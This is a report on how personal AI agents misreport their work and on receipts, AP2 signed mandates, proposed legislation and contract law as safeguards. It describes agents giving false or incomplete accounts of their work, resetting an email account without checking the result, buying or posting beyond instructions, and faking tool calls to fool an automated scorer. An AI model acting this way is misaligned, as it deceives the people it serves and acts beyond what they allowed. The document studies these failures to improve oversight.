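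After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though half the cases took less than 5.6 minutes. These figures cover only errors that somebody noticed.

### What users notice and complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied the problem through users' complaints. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, found 6,623 descriptions of agents handling a task in a way the user had not expected, and sorted these descriptions into 23 categories.

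Misrepresentation made up 17.3 percent of the complaints. In most of these cases, the agent reported actions it hadn't taken (10.3 percent of all complaints). In the rest, it made false statements about its working environment, tools or sources. One user's agent said it couldn't email anyone, although it had a Gmail connector. A user who believed this would see no reason to restrict the agent's access to email.

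Smyth and colleagues cite a similar share from a different source, where inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6 percent of the problems identified in 20,574 coding sessions. Both figures depend on users noticing and objecting, so neither measures how often reports are wrong.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who used agents often. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 failures, said whether they had experienced them, and rated how serious and how noticeable they were. The failures people had experienced most differed from those mentioned most on Reddit. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about agents that flattered them or apologized too much had experienced this failure, which is visible in the conversation itself.

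Participants tended to think that more serious failures were harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). False reports of completed actions were among the serious failures they expected to miss. These are opinions, since nobody tested whether participants could spot a false report. Their answers about which failures they had experienced also leave out any false reports they believed.

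After an agent misrepresented its work, participants commonly proposed checking the work by hand. Some did the same after other failures. One participant, whose agent had overstepped its task, made a habit of reviewing the changed files "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed."

### The secret that was still in the mailbox

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a case in which an agent did what it said it had done but was wrong about the result. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of OpenClaw agents fail. The agents had their own email accounts and broad control of the computers they ran on.

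A researcher named Natalie told an agent called Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. She later asked it to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it proposed resetting its whole email account, and she approved this twice. Ash then wiped the email setup on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. But its owner, Chris, found the email still in the mailbox on the website of Proton, the email provider.

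Ash had removed its own access to the mailbox but left the messages in it unchanged. The mistake might not have been visible from the log alone, because the reset had worked. Chris found it by checking the provider's copy. The next day, he asked Ash to summarize the previous day and post about it, and Ash's post included the line "Nuclear options work."

Another report by the same agent, Ash, was misleading because of what it left out. A researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch whether the file went stale. Ash started two background programs that had no instruction to stop, and announced "Setup Complete!" That was true, but the announcement didn't warn that both programs would keep running indefinitely on the owner's computer.

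Shapira and colleagues looked for individual examples of failure and did not measure how often failures occur. They also gave the agents more control of their computers than OpenClaw's default settings do, and they let people other than the owners message the agents directly, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against. But Ash's mistake did not depend on an unusual attack. Ash had no suitable tool, used a drastic substitute and did not check whether it had worked.

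### Why reports overstate the work

Many researchers suspect that training leads agents to misreport their work. Developers improve models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that a grader scores highly. If the grader can't check everything the agent did, a confident report of finished work may score better than an honest report of partial work. Smyth and colleagues point out that on easy tasks, an agent that does the work and an agent that claims to have done it look the same. On long, tedious tasks, doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

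They describe two ways this could happen. Graders may have missed false claims and rewarded them. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that false claims rarely arose, and the model never had to learn the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. More careful graders would address the first problem, and harder training tasks would address the second.

Some direct evidence supports the idea that graders are to blame. OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues mention a model that predicted the results of tool calls and learned to add assurances of success. A judge then gave it higher scores, although its predictions were no more accurate.

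OpenAI responded to o3's behavior by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Nobody tested the same models without this training, so it may still have had an effect. Admitting that a task is impossible is also different from admitting to skipping files in a task that could be done. Smyth and colleagues did not test these explanations, and neither they nor anyone they cite has shown that training caused the behavior on OverclaimBench.

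Some false reports have a simpler explanation, which is that the agent discarded the information it needed to report accurately. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors, kept only a summary line of the output, and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same summary line could appear alongside warnings.

Other behavior is harder to explain as a mistake. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, into OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls, which agents produced while expecting an automated scorer to inspect the transcripts. Trying to beat a test is very different from summarizing an errand, but the case is a reason not to assume that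 every false account is an honest error.

### From coding to errands

Almost all of this evidence comes from software work. The Texas Tech researchers looked for other kinds of tasks to study, but one collection recorded the agents' actions but not their prose, and the researchers did not process another in time.

Agents also overclaim on tasks that don't involve code. Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted only the two document tasks on OverclaimBench, and its reports were misleading in 34 of 40 runs. A parent might ask an agent to list every deadline in three months of email from a school. The agent could read only some of the messages and claim to have read them all, much as agents have done with files, and the parent would find out when a deadline passed.

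Agents probably skip less work on short errands, because there is less tedious work to skip. Booking one hotel room takes perhaps ten tool calls. The greater danger on these errands is that the agent omits or misstates something about the result, such as leaving out a refund condition or saying it deleted an email that still exists. The studies of coding agents are a poor guide to how often this happens, because the frequency depends on the records of shops, hotels and other companies.

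An agent's mistakes may also be harder to discover in errands than in programming. Maria can't make her booking again to check a report, whereas a developer can run the program again and can usually see what changed in the project's history.

Early complaints about consumer agents show what accurate reports would need to cover. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* relays accounts from TechCrunch of people testing Instinct, a personal assistant that connects to users' email, calendars and messages. Testers said that Instinct kept and summarized emails after they had revoked its access, and one said it had sent an email without their consent. These accounts concern what Instinct did more than how it described its work. But someone who revokes access will naturally assume that the agent has nothing left to summarize, so the agent would have to tell them what it had kept.

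Researchers don't appear to have compared a large sample of consumer agents' reports with what the agents did. Until they do, the safest lesson from coding is to distrust an agent's claim that it completed every part of a long job. Asking the agent what it skipped may not help much. Agents tested on OverclaimBench had instructions to explain the scope of their reviews, but most of those that had skipped files still gave a misleading answer.

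## Receipts and signed records of agent actions

A receipt is a short record of one completed action, written in plain words and linked to the instruction behind it. A party other than the agent issues it or can verify it. A receipt can be as accurate as the action log and easier to read, whereas the agent's self-report is easy to read but may misstate what happened.

The last requirement matters because the harness usually belongs to the company that makes the agent. A shop or bank keeps its own record of the same event, so its record can contradict both the agent and the agent's maker.

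Ordinary confirmation emails provide a partial record of what an agent has done. When Maria's agent booked the non-refundable hotel room, the hotel presumably emailed her the price and the cancellation terms. But the hotel didn't know what she had asked for, and its email went to an inbox that she lets the agent manage, where it may have looked like routine mail.

### What a useful receipt contains

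A good receipt for Maria's booking might read like this:

> Your agent booked one room in Montreal for June 12 to 14. **You will not get a refund if you cancel.** The room cost 358 dollars, charged to your everyday card at 7:04 p.m. You had asked for a hotel for your cousin's wedding at under 200 dollars a night. The agent did not ask you first because you allow it to book travel. The task reference is 4471.

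| Field | Why she needs it | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and result | To know what happened, or that an attempt failed | The hotel |
| Terms and remaining options | To act while she still can | The hotel |
| Amount, card and time | To recognize the charge later | The card company |
| Her instruction | To see whether the agent understood her | The agent's maker |
| Permission used | To know which setting to change | The agent's maker |
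| Task reference | To find the matching records elsewhere | Every company that stored it |

Muse's report to Matt Robb on the keyboard sale apparently left out the permission it had used. The refund line would have helped Maria most. If the hotel's software fills in that line for every booking, she doesn't depend on a model to include it.

No single company can confirm the whole receipt. The hotel doesn't have Maria's instruction, and the agent's maker has to rely on the agent or the hotel to report what the hotel did.

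### Find, but do not buy

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) shows what can go wrong when each company holds only part of the record. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the user disputes the charge.

The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's maker has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. These records may all be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the user gave.

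The order could go through because the agent had an access token that still allowed checkout, from a connection to the shop that the user may have set up weeks earlier. The shop received a valid token, but the instruction not to buy stayed with the agent's maker. The shop therefore had no way to tell that a purchase within the agent's granted scope was outside its intended scope.

Even matching the records takes work. The shop may know which company's agent placed the order but not which agent, and the payment service may identify the same customer by a different label. Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, ran into this problem in his doctoral research on data breaches. When an organization's identifier changed from one record to another, its history was left in incomplete pieces.

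He proposes that the agent's maker turn each user request into limits that other companies' software can check. For the shirt, the agent might be allowed to search for fifteen minutes, but not to buy anything or give another agent the power to buy. The user approves the limits, and the maker signs a record that ties them to the user's account and to that agent. The maker also keeps the user's original words so that an investigator can later check whether it translated them correctly. The agent includes a random task reference in every request it makes, and each company stores that reference.

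At checkout, the shop compares the order with the signed limits and refuses it. The user gets a receipt showing that the agent searched three stores and tried to buy a shirt without authorization. The receipt is useful even though the user paid nothing, because the agent misread a plain instruction and may do so again.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Payment companies have already built some of this. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open set of rules for purchases by agents. Google has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure sign-in, and the alliance is now working on a standard.

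AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has allowed an agent to buy or pay. The signer's software signs a mandate with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the mandate and that nobody has altered it since.

Mandates also contain hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a document, and changing a single character of the document changes the code. A mandate that includes the hash of a shopping cart therefore refers only to that cart.

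The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how the user is paying and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each type can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, approving one finished cart. An AP2 page for an earlier version uses the names intent, cart and payment mandates.

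The agent drafts the mandates, but the user approves them on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model. The user therefore sees the mandate itself rather than the agent's description of it.

#### When the user is present

Suppose Maria has her phone in her hand while her agent buys a suitcase.

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs it as a commitment to supply those goods.
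2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows them to Maria. She approves with a fingerprint, for example, and it signs both with her key. The hash of the shop's signed cart links the two.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies her card details. That company checks the mandate and issues a payment token.
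5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks the mandate against the cart and starts the payment.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this cart. The processor then signs a payment receipt, and the shop signs a checkout receipt.

Maria learns about as much from this as from any online checkout, and the specification notes that an ordinary one can often replace it.

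#### When the user is absent

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage, for at most $1,000, as soon as they become available. If Maria made this request, the agent would have to repeat back what it thought she wanted. She would then confirm, again with a fingerprint or similar check, that it may buy the tickets without her.

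The trusted surface signs two open mandates. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* allows the open checkout mandate to restrict the sellers and the items. The open payment mandate can restrict the budget and the cards. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.

The tickets go on sale after Maria has gone to bed. The agent fills a cart, the seller signs it, and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The seller receives the open and closed checkout mandates, and the credential provider receives the two payment mandates. Each recipient checks that the purchase is within Maria's limits. The agent must not present the same open mandates again unless it has a receipt showing that its first attempt was rejected. This rule is meant to stop one approval from producing several orders.

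A program can easily check whether tickets cost "no more than 1,000 dollars", but whether they are "close to the main stage" is a matter of judgment. If a seller can't tell whether the tickets meet Maria's conditions, it can require her to approve the purchase herself. This protects her from a bad guess, though the tickets may sell out while she sleeps.

| Document | Who signs if Maria is present | Who signs if she is absent |
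|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | Not used | Maria |
| Cart | Seller | Seller |
| Closed mandates | Maria | The agent |
| Checkout receipt | Seller | Seller |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor |

AP2 also allows a "Trusted Agent Provider" model, in which the company behind the agent signs with its own key instead of the user's, so a signature this table attributes to Maria may be the company's. In that case, the mandate proves that the company vouched for her consent, which is weaker evidence than her own signature if her dispute is with that company.

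#### Receipts and disputes

Because the seller and the payment processor sign AP2's receipts, an agent can't invent a purchase or alter the record of one without detection. They also sign receipts for attempts they reject. But these receipts are data for software to read, and under the specification they go to the agent and the payment companies, not to the user. According to AP2's documentation, someone should tell the user that a payment went through, but Maria still needs someone to turn the signed data into sentences. If the agent does that, it can leave out the same things it leaves out of its other reports.

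A fixed template in the harness or in a wallet app would be safer, but it would show the refund terms only if the signed cart included them. Under AP2, the cart's contents depend on the seller and the shopping standard the seller uses.

In a dispute, an investigator collects the mandates and receipts, verifies the signatures, and checks that each receipt refers to the right mandate. They also recompute the hash of the cart, which no longer matches if someone has since changed a price or an item, and check the purchase against any limits the user set. If everything matches, the documents are evidence of what the user and each company saw at the time.

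AP2 doesn't cover how to decide the dispute, how long companies must keep the documents, or how to get them. The agent or the shop may be able to provide the checkout mandate, but the specification has no automated way to request it. A user who discovers a strange charge four months later might find that nobody kept the proof.

### What mandates change in the shirt dispute

A shop that follows AP2 must receive a valid checkout mandate before it completes an order. The user who only wanted to look at shirts never signed one, so the agent has none to present and the shop refuses the sale. Under AP2, an agent may not buy until the user has agreed to the purchase, so nobody has to pass on an instruction not to buy. If the shop sells the shirt anyway, the missing mandate shows that it skipped the check.

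AP2 therefore closes the part of the gap that let an old access token count as permission to buy, but only at some shops. Under *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that AP2 works with, mandates apply only when both the shop and the agent's platform support them. Elsewhere the old token still works. A shop may not even know that it is dealing with an agent if the agent uses the customer's own browser and login.

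Old mandates can also lead to unwanted purchases. Suppose the user had signed an open mandate a week earlier for a shirt under 30 dollars, and it hadn't expired. AP2 does not specify how the agent chooses which mandates to use, so the agent could apply last week's permission to today's search. The shop would find a valid signature and a price within the limit. The instruction not to buy would exist only in the conversation with the agent, as it did without AP2.

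An agent can also misunderstand a request when it drafts the limits, a step the specification leaves to the agent's developer. Luitel's proposal is stronger here because the maker keeps the original words beside the limits.

According to its documentation, AP2 aims to give payment networks evidence to use in applying their own liability rules. As Luitel points out, it does not determine who bears the loss. A missing mandate should help the user argue for a refund, but whether they get one depends on those rules and on consumer law.

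### The AI AGENT Act and NIST's concept paper

US Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced a bill on July 21, 2026 that would require agents to keep records. The AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, is mainly about competition. Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to admit agents that users choose, and the companies offering those agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In exchange for access, the agents would owe duties to their users. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Warner's office compares these duties to those of a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act in another person's interest.

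Section 3(g) of the June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) says an agent "shall maintain real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and make them available to the user on request. Records that the user has told the agent to delete are exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that analyzed the bill after its introduction, also describes a duty to keep real-time, auditable records.

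Under the draft, users could not waive this duty by contract, terms of service or any other form of consent. Clicking "Allow Always" would therefore not release an agent from keeping records. Robb's permission could still have let Muse send the message, but he would have had a right to see the record of it.

However, the draft guarantees a log, not a receipt. Users would have to ask for it, which Maria would have had no reason to do, and the duty doesn't require plain words or a link to the user's instruction. The exception for deleted records protects privacy, but an agent that misread "clean up my old files" could also delete the evidence of its own mistakes and treat the deletion as something the user had directed.

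The draft also gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, 180 days to identify open protocols or develop standards where none exist. These would cover how to prove that a user delegated authority to an agent, revoke that authority quickly, and keep auditable records of what the agent did. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. In his example of the shirt dispute, the bill would require the agent's maker to hand over an accurate record, which the user already had.

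The bill also has no rule for dividing losses among users, sellers, platforms and agent companies when an agent acts without authorization, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The draft sets up a working group of federal agencies on harm from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake", but the group's task covers harm to businesses and the government, not to users.

The U.S. Senate record lists Warner as the bill's only sponsor and shows that the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote its analysis. Unless Congress passes the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, Warner or another member will have to reintroduce it. Passage looks unlikely in the time left. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that the Republican senator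 Ted Cruz blocked a different AI bill of Warner's in September by objecting to passing it by unanimous consent.

In February 2026, before Warner introduced his bill, NIST published a draft concept paper on how an agent can prove its authority, connect that authority to a person and produce records that others can verify. By Luitel's account, the proposed first stage covers agents working inside organizations, where the organization has more control over the agents and the systems they reach. It excludes agents that arrive from untrusted outside sources, and NIST may take up public-facing or individual agents later. The first stage would therefore leave out an agent that shops for its user across several companies' sites.

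### A signature without understanding

A valid signature proves that someone used a key to approve a text, but not that they read it or knew what it would lead to. AP2 describes the trusted surface as a place for obtaining informed consent, but approving with a fingerprint can become as automatic as clicking through a permission prompt.

Even careful reading may not be enough. Suppose Maria had signed an open mandate for a hotel in Montreal on her dates at under 200 dollars a night. The non-refundable rate meets all of those limits, so the agent would have stayed within the mandate, and the hotel could produce her signature in a dispute. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, calls mandates a durable record of consent, but that durability could be a disadvantage for Maria.

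Developers can add new kinds of limits to AP2, so they could define a "refundable only" condition for travel. But Maria would have to think of using it, and she didn't think about refunds. It would help more if travel mandates included that condition unless the user removed it. Having the agent repeat the task back can also help the user catch a misunderstanding, but not a risk that neither of them mentions.

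Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people understand the mandates they sign. Until someone does, mandates are best seen as a way to prove what a user approved and to stop purchases they never approved. It is still unclear whether mandates make users better informed.

### Privacy

Detailed purchase records can reveal a person's health, religion or plans, and they are easier to combine when several companies share a task reference. Luitel acknowledges that even a random reference can link someone's activity across services. He wants references to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

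AP2 restricts what each company sees. The shop gets the checkout mandate, and the payment companies get the payment mandate. The agent must reveal only the limits that each company needs to check. A shop doesn't need to know, for instance, that Maria would have paid twice as much. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a related framework that Kaushik describes, also gives shops and card issuers different views of the same signed evidence.

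The payment mandate identifies the cart by its hash, so the card network can match the payment to the cart without seeing the items. Someone could still work out the items by hashing many likely carts and looking for a match. To prevent this, AP2 requires the shop to use a kind of signature that differs each time, even for identical carts, which makes the hash impractical to guess.

These measures protect Maria from the shop and the card company more than from the maker of her agent, because the agent handles both mandates and both receipts. They also don't settle how long anyone should keep the records. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* argues more broadly that Warner's draft depends on privacy and security protections that are not yet in place.

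### Actions that are not purchases

Most of what a personal agent does involves no payment. Robb's trouble began with a message that gave out his address, which a payment mandate would not have covered. Besides shopping, Luitel's examples include an agent that submits a benefits appeal or requests a prescription refill. In those cases, it may be easy to prove that the agent had access to the service but hard to prove that the user authorized that particular request.

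Signed mandates could also work for agent actions other than shopping. AP2 builds on a more general framework for authorizing agents, and a pharmacy could require a signed mandate before accepting a refill request. But shops have a reason to check mandates because they may lose money in a dispute, while a person who receives an email from an agent has neither a mandate nor the software to check one.

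A mail provider could issue a receipt for each message an agent sends, since it has a record of what the agent sent and when. It couldn't confirm that the user had wanted the message sent. A receipt for every message would also make the few that matter hard to find, and the provider would probably need a language model to pick those out.

Signed records also depend on the service the agent uses enforcing its own rules. In the gym case, the booking software let an agent cancel a stranger's place without checking whose place it was. A company that skips this check is unlikely to ask for a mandate.

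## Messages and agreements sent in a user's name

A person who receives a message from an agent usually has no mandate or receipt to check, so they act on the words and the name on the account. The message changes what they know and expect, whereas a file that an agent puts in the wrong folder affects only the user, who can move it back. The recipient may drive across town or turn down another buyer because of the message, and it may also bind the user to a contract.

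### Five things a message can do

Suppose Maria asks her agent to sell an old bicycle online. The agent might write any of these to a buyer:

| Type | Agent's message | Effect on the buyer | Whether Maria can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "The brakes are new." | He relies on it in deciding whether to buy | She can correct it, but he may already have acted on it |
| Offer | "It's yours for 120 dollars." | He can make a contract by saying yes | Generally yes, until he accepts |
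| Acceptance | "Yes, 100 dollars is fine." | He has a deal on the terms he proposed | Generally only if he agrees |
| Promise | "I'll keep it for you until Saturday." | He stops looking elsewhere | She can break it, but may owe him something |
| Disclosure | "I'm at 14 Elm Street, home after six." | He knows where she lives and when she is in | No |

In common-law countries, Maria's promise to hold the bicycle often isn't legally binding if the buyer gives nothing in exchange, but he will still be annoyed if she breaks it. A disclosure can also do harm without a contract, even if it is entirely true.

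One message can do several of these things. "Yes, 100 dollars is fine, come to 14 Elm Street at eight" is an acceptance, a promise and a disclosure. A standing permission to message buyers, like Robb's, covers all three.

### The dating profile on MoltMatch

An agent can also raise other people's expectations when nothing is for sale. The Star's *Hot bots*, a report from the news agency AFP, describes a case from February 2026. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, wanted to explore what his OpenClaw agent could do, so he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms. The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening potential dates.

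Luo had not asked for the profile, which said he would build you a custom AI tool and then "take you on a midnight ride to watch the city lights". He told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile didn't show who he really was.

He could have found out at several points. When he gave the instruction, he could have named the sites he meant, though few people would expect "other platforms" to include a dating site. When the agent chose MoltMatch, the harness could have notified him, because software can recognize and report every new account. His best chance was probably to read the profile before it went live, since it was a short text about himself that he could have judged in seconds.

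Once the profile was public, other people's agents could act on it. Luo had no matches when AFP reported on him, so probably nobody was waiting for a reply. If he had first learned of the profile through a match, he would have had to disappoint someone to correct what his agent had done.

AFP found that one of the site's most popular profiles, with nine matches, used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no agent and did not use dating apps. Andy Chun of Hong Kong Polytechnic University thought someone had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used her pictures. Better logs and prompts would not have helped Chong, because the agent was not hers.

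### Apparent authority

Agency law has long dealt with representatives who exceed their instructions. A principal can be bound through apparent authority if another person reasonably believes the representative may act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Suppose a shop owner puts a clerk behind the counter and privately forbids discounts. A customer who gets an ordinary discount can usually keep it, because the owner made the clerk look authorized and the customer couldn't know about the ban.

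Maria's position looks similar, because she connected the agent to her account and buyers can't see her minimum price. But the doctrine doesn't fit her case well. It was developed for representatives who are legal persons, and software is not one. It also assumes that the customer knows he is dealing with a representative. A buyer who gets a message from Maria's account thinks he is talking to Maria, so he has no belief about her agent's authority, and the question is whether the message counts as hers.

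### Contracts formed by electronic agents

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for state legislatures by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, helps answer this question. Every US state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an overview by the law firm Proskauer.

The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without reviewing each one. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Massachusetts has enacted the rule in nearly the same words (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*).

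Maria therefore can't get out of a sale just by proving she never read the messages. But section 14 doesn't make every message from an agent a contract. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, whether the two sides agreed, and whether a mistake undoes the deal.

According to the official comments, a contract can exist even when nobody intended that particular deal, because an electronic agent is a tool and the necessary intention comes from programming and using it. This reasoning works well for one of the comments' examples, a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain inventory information, because the owner chose the conditions for the order. But Maria wrote only a sentence or two, and a model she didn't program decided what to say to the buyer.

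The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws expected that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to cover it. Courts would therefore probably treat today's AI agents as electronic agents, but it is harder to argue that their users intended the results.

The act also gives more protection to the person dealing with the machine than to the person using it. Suppose a buyer types $1,000 when he means $100, and Maria's agent gives him no chance to correct it. He can cancel if he promptly tells her about the error, returns anything he received and has not benefited from it. If her agent makes the same sort of mistake, she has no such right and must rely on the general law of mistake. The drafters wanted to encourage businesses to add confirmation screens to their systems.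 Maria is now in the same position as those businesses, although she can't redesign her agent.

### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) wrote its Model Law on Automated Contracting with AI systems in mind. It is a text that countries can adopt, not a binding treaty. Under article 5, the lack of human review of the system's actions is not enough on its own to make a contract invalid.

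Article 7 determines to whom a system's actions are attributed. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, which they can do by accepting an online platform's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. The official guide adds that this person does not need to know about the system's individual operations.

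Article 8 provides an exception for surprises. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, the other side can't rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it

If Maria's agent offers a 900-dollar bicycle for 9 dollars, a buyer should probably realize there has been a mistake, but if it accepts 100 dollars when she wanted 120, the buyer can't tell. The exception therefore covers obvious errors better than the ordinary misunderstandings that personal agents are likely to produce.

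The UNCITRAL model law leaves it to other law to determine whether Maria can recover her loss from the company that made the agent.

Businesses may soon have standard wording for these questions. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains model terms drafted with UNCITRAL. The European Law Institute had not approved the May draft, which covers only contracts between businesses. Two strangers arranging the sale of a bicycle are unlikely to negotiate such terms, so the platform's rules matter more to them.

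### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a machine's statements concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

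In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay a customer, Moffatt, about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

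The Air Canada case helps people who receive a machine's messages, because the tribunal did not let the company blame its chatbot. But it doesn't show that a consumer is bound by a personal agent's deals. The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they are harmed by relying on, and did not decide whether a chatbot had formed a contract. Air Canada was also a business answering its customers through a system it had chosen for its own website. A private seller is much less able to test an agent and may not owe a buyer the same care. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

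No ruling about a consumer's own agent seems to be comparably well known, so any prediction about how a court would treat Maria is partly a guess.

### Whether the keyboard sale was a contract

Robb lives in Toronto, so the US act and the UNCITRAL text are useful only as comparisons for his keyboard sale. Ontario's rules might lead to a different result.

Under ordinary contract principles, a listing usually invites offers. The buyer made an offer, and Muse accepted it from Robb's account and told the buyer where to collect the keyboard. The buyer at first said only that he would try to come, according to NDTV Profit, but he later confirmed. By then the two sides had settled the item, price, place and time.

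If this was a contract, it was between the buyer and Robb. Muse can't be a party because it is not a legal person. Meta supplied the software but did not offer to sell the keyboard. The UNCITRAL guide lists factors that help identify whose action it was, including who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. Robb put Muse in charge of his listings and would have received the money. Meta controlled much of how Muse worked, but on balance the factors point to Robb.

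Robb probably could not have relied on the exception for surprises. He thought Muse would check with him before accepting an offer, and he had some reason to expect this because the agent was advertised as asking before sensitive actions. But he had asked it to handle sales, and accepting offers is part of selling. Meta also warns that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", according to the Los Angeles Times, although such a general warning gives users little idea of which mistakes to expect. In any case, the exception's other condition probably wasn't met, because nothing in the messages suggested to the buyer that Robb didn't know about the deal.

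Robb's better argument is that neither side meant to be legally bound. People selling cheap used goods online often change their minds before pickup, and a court might see the chat as a plan to meet and complete the sale in person. This is plausible for a keyboard listed at $15, but much weaker for a car.

Muse apparently hinted that Robb would sell another item for less than his minimum, and whether such a message commits him can depend on its wording. "He might go lower" only invites a bid, but "you can have it for that price" is an offer the buyer could accept immediately. Robb's minimum was an instruction to Muse, and it would not protect him from a buyer who had never seen it.

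### The buyer who relied on the message

The buyer, who had done nothing wrong, waited outside for 23 minutes, the last 11 of them after Robb's account sent him the false reply "Yep I'm here!" The reply did not change the terms of the sale, but it gave him a reason to keep waiting.

The buyer couldn't see Robb's settings or tell that only an agent was reading his messages. Under section 15 of the US act, an electronic message counts as received once it reaches a system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if no individual knows it has arrived. By that standard, the buyer's messages from outside the building had reached Robb. So users who hand an inbox to an agent may be treated as having received notices that only the agent has read.

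There is a good case for making the user bear the loss in such a dispute. The user chose the agent, gave it access to the account and stood to gain from the sale, while the other person had no say in which agent was used or what it could access. If users could cancel whenever an agent surprised them, they could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones.

The main objection is that the user may know almost as little as the buyer about what the agent did. Robb misunderstood one setting, and Meta was far better able to prevent the result. This is a strong reason to let users recover losses from the agent's maker, but a weaker reason to leave the buyer with the loss, since he had even less control than Robb.

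In practice, the law mattered little here, because the buyer and Robb made peace. No refund could have taken back the address anyway.

### Saying that an agent wrote the message

The buyer would at least have known from a label on the message that Robb might not have read it. He could then have asked for confirmation before setting out. People who never use an agent will still receive messages from other people's agents, so such labels matter to them too, even though they have no agent settings to change.

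"Sent by Matt's agent; Matt has not read this" would have been far more useful to the buyer than "Written with AI", which could also describe a message that the user carefully read and approved. The harness should add that line, since it has a record of whether anyone approved the message, and a model might leave the line out.

A label also needs to come with a way to reach the user, because if the buyer had replied "Is Matt actually home?", Muse might have answered that too.

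Labels would probably not release users from their agents' agreements. The US act's comments use an online bookshop as an example of a valid automated transaction, even though people know that the shop's website is automated. But a label could affect what the other side should have suspected, because someone who knows that an agent wrote an absurdly generous offer has more reason to check it with the user. A label might also attract people who want to trick the agent into accepting bad terms.

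Labeling content as written by an agent achieves little on its own. Everyone using MoltMatch could know that agents were communicating for users, but Luo's profile still misrepresented him and Chong's photographs still appeared without her consent. A label does not make the content accurate, and the recipient learns from it but the user does not.
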